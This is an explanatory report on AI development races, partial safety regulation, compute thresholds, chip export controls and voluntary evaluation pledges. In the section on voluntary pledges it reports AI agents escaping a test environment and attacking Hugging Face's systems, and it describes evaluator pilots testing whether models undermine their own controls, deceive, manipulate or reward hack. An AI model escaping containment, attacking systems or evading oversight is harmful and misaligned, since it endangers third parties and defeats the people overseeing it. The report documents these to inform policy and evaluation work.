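Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends. Several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at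 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader is 0.2 ahead in skill, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.2. Winning would be worth almost s − 0.2 to the follower, while losing would be worth 0.5 × s. The follower prefers to lose as long as s is no more than 0.4. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

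A rule that binds only one team can be added to the example.

| Who must meet a minimum safety level | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leader, at least 0.5 | Follower | 0.3 | 70% |
| Leader, at least 0.8 | Follower | 0.6 | 40% |
| Follower, at least 0.5 | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| Both, at least 0.5 | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

A mild rule for the leader makes things worse, because it lets a less careful follower win. A strict rule for the leader also lets the follower win, but the follower can then be fairly careful and still be faster. Binding the follower gives the best result, whether or not the rule also covers the leader. The leader becomes more careful on its own when there is no follower close behind that can cut corners.

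This depends on the follower fearing a disaster as much as the leader does. A follower that thought the danger was imaginary would ignore safety whatever the leader did. The model also has only one round, so no team can respond when another slows down.

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many steps, in which safe development is slower and more expensive. A developer that neglects safety risks a disaster that harms only itself. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends this model with regulators that may catch unsafe developers and slow them down.

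Suppose that cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast and that the prize is large compared with the cost of safety. In the model, when the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, two developers would be better off if both were safe. But if developers copy whichever approach has done best, they settle on safe development only when the risk exceeds about 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between those figures. Below 33%, it slows developers down for too little benefit, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation.

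An outsider in this model is a developer that no regulator can catch. A safe member that competes with an unsafe outsider loses the whole prize and still has to pay for its safety measures.

### When a rival stops too

A one-round model of a race can't show whether a visible pause would lead a rival to pause too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both have stopped.

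A firm continues as long as advancing would raise its profit by a larger percentage than the risk. For example, suppose another year of development would raise profits by 8% for a firm that is level with its rival, but by only 4% for a firm whose rival never got started. Suppose also the annual risk rises steadily from zero. A firm without serious competition would stop when the risk reached 4%. Two competing firms might continue past that point, but not beyond 8%, because by then even getting ahead of a rival that has stopped isn't worth the risk. If one stops at 8%, the other sees it and stops too.

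Leakage in this model is never positive. A rival's progress either raises the value of a firm's own progress or leaves it unchanged, so a firm whose rival stops early has no reason to go further than it otherwise would. In the ten-user game, by contrast, members' restraint raised the return on every unit that outsiders used. Which case AI competition more closely resembles depends on why developers are racing. A developer afraid of falling behind can relax when its rival slows down, while one that sees a chance to capture the market may speed up.

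The result also depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other has stopped. If the news travels slowly enough, both firms may continue until disaster is certain. Even when it travels faster, each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has. Distrust also discourages stopping first, because a firm gains little by doing so if it thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops. At moderate levels of trust, slightly faster news can even make stopping less likely, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

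*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can change speed at any time and resume after a pause. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research, and a pause removes the risk only once the research has caught up.

Suppose that profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and that safety research advances at half their top speed. By the model's formula, moving at the pace of safety research is then more profitable for the pair than racing if racing carries an effective risk above 10% a year. Each firm may still prefer to break away, however. The model has three cases:

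- At low risk, the firms race.
- At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint can sustain themselves, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- At high risk, racing can no longer sustain itself but restraint can.

In the restrained outcome, a firm that has fallen behind keeps racing while the leader pauses. The follower would have raced anyway, so this is not leakage, and it adds no danger until the follower catches up. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new technology for a while before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

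Both models leave out any developer that would survive the disaster or doesn't believe in it. They also treat disaster only as a loss of profit, but firms that cared about the wider damage would be more willing to slow down.

### A weak rule for one of two partners

A partial rule can also backfire between companies that work together. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. The maker first brings the product to some level of safety, g. The specialist then raises it to a final level, S. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two companies share, and each pays for its own work. With an equal split and the simplest numbers,

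maker's profit = S ÷ 2 − g²

specialist's profit = S ÷ 2 − (S − g)²

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 and the final product reaches 0.5. The table shows what happens under various minimum levels.

| Minimum safety level | Maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
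| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Maker must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Maker must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the law requires the specialist to do at least 0.40 in safety work, the maker does none because it can rely on the specialist to do that much. The specialist does 0.15 more than before and the maker does 0.25 less, a leakage rate of 167%.

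A rule for the specialist alone backfires when the minimum it sets is lower than the safety level the companies would reach without it and the maker earns more by letting the specialist barely comply. In this example, minimums between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. Lower ones have no effect, and higher ones improve safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

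Regulating only the maker improves safety here, but it reduces the maker's profit from 0.19 to 0.13. Regulating both companies doubles safety compared with no rule, and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to do the extra safety work, but neither could trust the other to do its part. The specialist moves last and would have saved money by stopping early.

These companies are partners, so the analysis does not show what happens when a rule binds one of two rivals. It does show a danger in regulating only the businesses that use an AI model, especially if the law requires less than those businesses already do.

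### Is there a lasting lead to lose?

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a lasting lead. He is answering opponents of restraint, who often argue that a country that slows down will lose its lead for good. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that regulation does not slow innovation much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. If he is right, a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead gives up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months.

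The gap has not kept closing at that rate. On Epoch AI's index, the lag of open-weight models grew slightly, from three months to four. Many of those models are Chinese, and the comparison is only approximate. A lead of several months could also matter a great deal if AI systems were just starting to speed up AI research.

Rapid diffusion also weakens the case for acting alone. If a rival is only a few months behind and can keep advancing without copying the leader, a leader that slows down loses little lasting advantage, but it also delays dangerous systems by only a few months. If the rival depends on copying, the delay could be much longer.

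*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a country's opponent more likely to race, so the country can't treat the other side's speed as given. That would weaken another argument for racing, that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by racing whatever its opponent does. If the paper is right, slowing down could lead the other side to slow down too, provided that it can see the change and believes it is real.

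## Do compute thresholds leave out the developers that matter?

Some laws bind only AI developers that use a very large amount of computation to train a model. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is the total above which a legal duty applies. Developers that stay below the threshold, or that the law cannot reach, are outsiders.

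### Why laws count operations

Lawmakers would like to regulate models according to how dangerous they are, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer does know roughly how much compute it is about to use. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from), using 37 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

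Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why compute thresholds appealed to governments. For several years, models became more capable as developers used more compute and data, and researchers could roughly predict by how much. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which officials can track. Only a few wealthy companies can afford such runs, so a high threshold exempts everyone else. But capability also has other sources, so training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

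### Who the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are comparable. These rules took effect in August 2025 and apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials need some cutoff to decide which models deserve their attention.

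The United States had a federal threshold for about fifteen months. President Biden's executive order 14110, from October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. It also covered data centres with a theoretical capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025.

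California law still uses this threshold. The state's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Everyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it before or when releasing it, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than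 $1 billion in damage.

New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same coverage. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*.

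| Law | Compute line | Revenue line for the fullest duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption) | None | Since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | From January 2027, with risk plans and audits from January 2028 |
| US order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | October 2023 to January 2025 |

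Illinois goes furthest of the three states. Its bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Suppose four developers each offer a model in Europe and in all three states. Once all the duties apply, the laws would treat them very differently.

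| Developer | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue of $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue of $100 million | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, revenue of $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, revenue of $2 billion | Ordinary duties, unless the Commission designates the model | None |

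None of the state laws limits how large a model anyone may train. They mainly require developers to plan for risks, tell the public and the authorities about them, and follow their own plans. Publishing a safety plan frees up almost nothing for exempt developers to use, unlike obeying a fishing quota, which leaves fish for others to catch. The main drawback of exempting a developer is therefore that the authorities may not learn about its risks or accidents.

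### Developers beyond the law's reach

The jurisdiction gap consists of developers that neither operate nor sell where a law applies, and on paper it is narrow. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and Illinois uses similar wording for its yearly disclosure statement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major developer in the world.

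Rules are harder to enforce against a distant developer. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, but a foreign company with no office, bank account or paying customers in the United States could ignore the fine. Although legally in violation, such a company is in practice as free as one the law doesn't cover.

Illinois also leaves out governments. Its duties apply only to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory that trained a frontier model would not be covered.

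A model that nobody sells in a jurisdiction can still harm the people who live there, for example if someone abroad uses it to attack their hospitals' computers. A law that applies based on where a model is sold protects customers well but is less effective against this kind of risk.

### Developers below the line

California's legislators left smaller developers out on purpose. In the law's opening findings, they said they aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

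Compute thresholds can leave out highly capable models. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 performed close to the best closed models of its day, yet its training compute was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Today's leading open-weight models may well have used more compute.

Developers that keep building larger models will pass the compute threshold even if the law doesn't change. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue condition delays coverage for companies that grow quickly. If a developer's revenue jumps from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028, California's most extensive duties start only in 2029.

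### The same capability for less compute

The time gap arises because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Suppose that a certain capability needs C operations today and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years it needs

C ÷ gᵗ

If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ a year later, and a developer could then match it without crossing the American threshold. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀ g years, which is about 2.1 years when g is 3 and 1.3 years when g is 6.

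| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after one year, if 3 × 10²⁶ today | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 years | 6.4 years |
| 3x | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 4x | 0.75 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 6x | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |

Estimates of the real rate cover most of this range. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. For language models, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), or 2.8x a year (1.8x to 5.3x). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed about 4x in early 2025. These figures may overstate what small developers gain, because Gundlach and colleagues (2025)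 found that much of the measured progress depends on training at large scale and that small models have improved far more slowly.

Developers just behind the leaders gain little from waiting. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of only 1.7 in six months. A developer six months behind can therefore match the leader's model and stay below the threshold only if that model used less than 1.7 times the threshold. The developers that eventually fall below it are those two or three years behind.

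Whether the developers below a compute threshold matter depends on the danger. If the worst risks come from whatever system is most advanced, a fixed threshold keeps covering the right developers, because the leaders move further above it each year. But if a model can help someone build a biological weapon, that ability stays dangerous even after newer models can do more. The threshold would cover the first developers to reach that ability but miss many of the later ones, who can reach it with less compute.

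Lowering the threshold over time could keep a fixed capability covered. If the training compute needed for that capability falls threefold each year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ within three years, close to the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. By then it would cover many of the smaller companies that California wanted to exempt.

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier. As the frontier advances, these reviews may lead the state to raise its compute threshold rather than lower it. The European Commission's power to designate individual models is better suited to the time gap because it doesn't depend on how much compute a model needed, but the Commission must still find the model and have enough staff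 to assess it.

### Would developers move away?

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares AI developers to merchants who escaped a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. Its author, Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work somewhere with fewer rules, and that avoiding such rules could become a competitive advantage. He gives no example of a developer that has moved.

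A steelworks that leaves Europe no longer needs European permits for the carbon it emits. But an AI developer that moves its laboratory out of California still has to follow California's law as long as Californians can use its models. To escape the law, it also has to stop serving Californians. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year and customers in the regulated places bring in $200 million in profit. Moving the laboratory saves nothing, while leaving the market saves $10 million and loses $200 million.

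A developer that earned only $5 million in those places would do better to leave. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, warned at a December panel on state AI laws that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and might lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. His warning applies better to other state AI laws, because few small businesses train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

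In the known cases, companies withheld products rather than moving laboratories. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in a ProMarket summary of their research that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act, since Apple's stated reason in 2024 was a European competition law. They also count as leakage only if the European rules lead the companies to do something riskier elsewhere.

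Complying may cost too little for relocation to show up. Europe's carbon permits were cheap in their early years, and researchers found no sign that industry had moved away. A threshold law that forced developers to delay a model for a year would be a much stronger test for relocation than one that requires a safety plan.

### Does market access spread the rules?

Access to a large market can also lead outsiders to follow rules that don't bind them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes two forms of it. Companies may apply European rules to everything they sell, or other governments may copy the rules into their own laws. After the EU adopted its data protection law, Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and California and Brazil passed laws that drew on it.

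The company version requires that a business can't easily take its sales elsewhere and that making separate products for separate markets is expensive. Suppose following a European rule everywhere would cost a developer an extra $5 million, while keeping a separate European product would cost $20 million. The developer would then follow the rule everywhere. But if the rule removed a feature that earned $100 million outside Europe, the developer would keep two products.

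By this reasoning, the testing and planning duties in threshold laws should spread to other countries fairly easily. A developer that has tested a model for dangerous abilities to sell it in Europe doesn't need to test the same model again for Brazil, and anyone can read its published safety plan. Restrictions on what a model may do for its users are easier to confine to one market, because the developer can switch off a feature in a single country.

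Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the success of the data protection law. He argues that AI's risks are less certain than those of data collection, and that the market may not be concentrated in a few large companies. He also finds the Act very procedural and open-ended, whereas a global standard would need to be clear. He expects governments to watch one another and copy selectively. But his August 2025 article is a forecast, written before anyone could observe the Act's effects.

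New York and Illinois have already copied California's threshold. New York's original law covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. After Illinois's legislature passed its bill, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judged in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states had in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same frontier models across the country. A developer below the threshold in California is therefore below it in the other two states as well.

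Not every state that considers these rules adopts them. A Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). President Trump has also tried to override state AI laws, but by late November his administration had done so only through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

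Congress may settle the matter with the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

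In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game in which governments compete with one another and companies choose whether to comply, evade the rules or leave. Their ProMarket summary describes four possible global outcomes, each with different consequences for rules that cover only some developers.

| Outcome | What governments and companies do | What happens to outsiders |
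|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Each country sets its own rules and tolerates some evasion | They stay outside |
| International harmonisation | Countries align their rules through treaties or mutual recognition | They become members |
| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | Companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere | They follow the rules without being bound |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on incompatible rules, and companies build separate products or leave | They stay outside, in separate markets |

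Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to fragmentation, with countries cooperating only where they gain a lot, because governments see AI as a matter of national power. They consider both harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. One sign they cited was a provision in a bill before Congress that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it 99 to 1, and three large states then passed threshold laws. So rules have spread within the United States more than their forecast might suggest, though this doesn't contradict what they expect between countries.

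### Can outsiders be denied compute?

A developer in China that sells only in China has no reason to follow American or European rules. Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit what such developers can build by restricting sales of advanced chips. Caputo describes the purpose as keeping the chips needed for massive training runs away from American adversaries, particularly China. Like guarding the boundary of a fishery, these restrictions don't require the outsider's consent.

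US limits on advanced chip exports have changed repeatedly. In early 2025, the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, most countries could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips from 2025 to 2027 unless they met security conditions, and adversaries could import effectively none. The Trump administration dropped that system before companies had to comply. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

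By May 2026, the US government had licensed 879,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to congressional committee figures reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format commonly used for training. At 40% of that rate, a developer needs about 32,000 of the chips for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The licensed chips would therefore have been enough for about 27 such training runs at once, and Tencent's 150,000 chips alone would have been enough for four.

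However, Lau and colleagues report that none of the licensed chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, it still sells weaker chips there, worth $2.4 billion in the three months to October.

Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that allegedly helped provide restricted chips to China.

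Congress is considering stricter limits. In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, but Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, gives a minimum of 18 months.
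- The Chip Security Act is meant to let officials tell which country an exported chip ends up in.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of the equipment that China needs to make its own chips.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Several hundred thousand chips would have been enough for several training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but 10,000 would have been too few to complete one in 90 days, even if a single developer had bought them all.

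Export controls that leak can still keep a developer from carrying out a large training run, which needs many chips in one place, because a smuggler's customers may each have only a few hundred. But efficiency gains reduce the number of chips required. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today will take about 11,000 next year and 3,600 the year after, so the same amount of smuggling will let more and more developers reach today's capabilities.

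## Can evaluation rules and slowdown pledges hold when some developers stay out?

AI developers have also promised to go beyond these laws by testing their models for dangerous abilities, letting independent evaluators check the work and, in some cases, holding a model back if the results are bad. Most of these promises are voluntary, so a developer can stay out by not signing.

### Who has signed what

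At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes one way to comply with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Two more arrangements came in September 2026, after a serious accident. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment in July, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft then called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum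 Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed their calls. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI.

| Arrangement | Members | Outsiders and partial members | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu; four joined later | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign | No penalties, and each company sets its own thresholds |
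| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about 20 others | xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta refused; no major Chinese developer signed | Still voluntary, but the Commission has had power to enforce the underlying law since August |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges (September 2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI | The heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the idea; Meta's did not join the call | Evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to four pilots |
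| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Amazon, AMD, Microsoft and Palantir attended but did not sign | No legal force |

(The EU row follows the list that the Commission published in August 2025. The last row follows Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.)

A developer that doesn't sign the EU code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. A company that stays out of the White House accord has no comparable obligation.

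Meta did sign the accord, which is much less demanding. It describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examines the wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord mostly states what the companies "believe" each of them "should" do. Government lawyers would strike out those words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment phrased that way.

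That reading is slightly too harsh, since IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a later line in which the companies call themselves "committed to doing this". But the accord has no deadline or penalty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. The companies may have signed only because they had to give up so little, which would fit the coalition models.

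Testing alone drives few customers to developers outside the agreement. A member that tests a model and still releases it on schedule spends some money but loses no customers. If bad results lead the member to delay the release, however, some of its customers may switch to a rival that did not test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that embedded evaluators are the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. His company, Anthropic, committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

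So far, Anthropic has gone further. Since October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

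In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo's access is limited in scope, but it may tell the public what those limits are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

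Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the pilots fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and does not mention Altman's pledge, made 17 days before OpenAI signed the accord. If Mowshowitz is right, the weaker accord gave OpenAI a respectable way to do less than it had promised.

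The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, that their pay not depend on what they find, and that each developer admit several evaluation organisations. But the developers still choose who evaluates them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

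Even a free and honest evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains that it is hard to apply a test's results to other settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. It should be easier to confirm that a company stopped a training run on the day it said it would. Confirming this matters more for a slowdown pledge, because in Fudenberg and Koh's models a firm stops only if it can see that its rival has stopped.

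### Clauses about rivals

Some developers' safety rules account for other developers who aren't bound by them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what safeguards a model needs before release. In April 2025, the company added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

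The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if the people it blocks can go elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 900 people from planning cyberattacks, and all 900 turn to an equally capable rival model that blocks half of them. The other 450 succeed, so the leakage rate is 50% and the safeguards have still prevented 450 attacks. The rate reaches 100% only if the rival blocks nobody, and only then could OpenAI drop its safeguards without adding to the harm.

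OpenAI's condition about overall risk therefore effectively requires leakage to be close to 100%. Taken literally, the clause should rarely apply, because some attackers won't switch and the rival's model may be months behind. The condition about staying ahead of the rival is much weaker. If OpenAI blocks 90% of attempts and the rival blocks 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still satisfy it.

Anthropic's clause concerns development as well as release. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others carry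 on, the least careful ones will set the pace. A mild rule for the leader had this effect in the two-team race.

If a pledge requires developers to pause only when they have a lead, two developers who are level don't have to pause, even if both would be willing to stop together. A promise to pause once named rivals agree to do the same would work better in that case. Like a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries ratify it, the promise wouldn't hold a developer back if the others refused.

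Such clauses are not leakage under the definitions used here, because the members are the ones who change what they do. The members are closer to Hardin's "angels", who stop holding back when they see others gain. In a joint statement in July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged this "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support.

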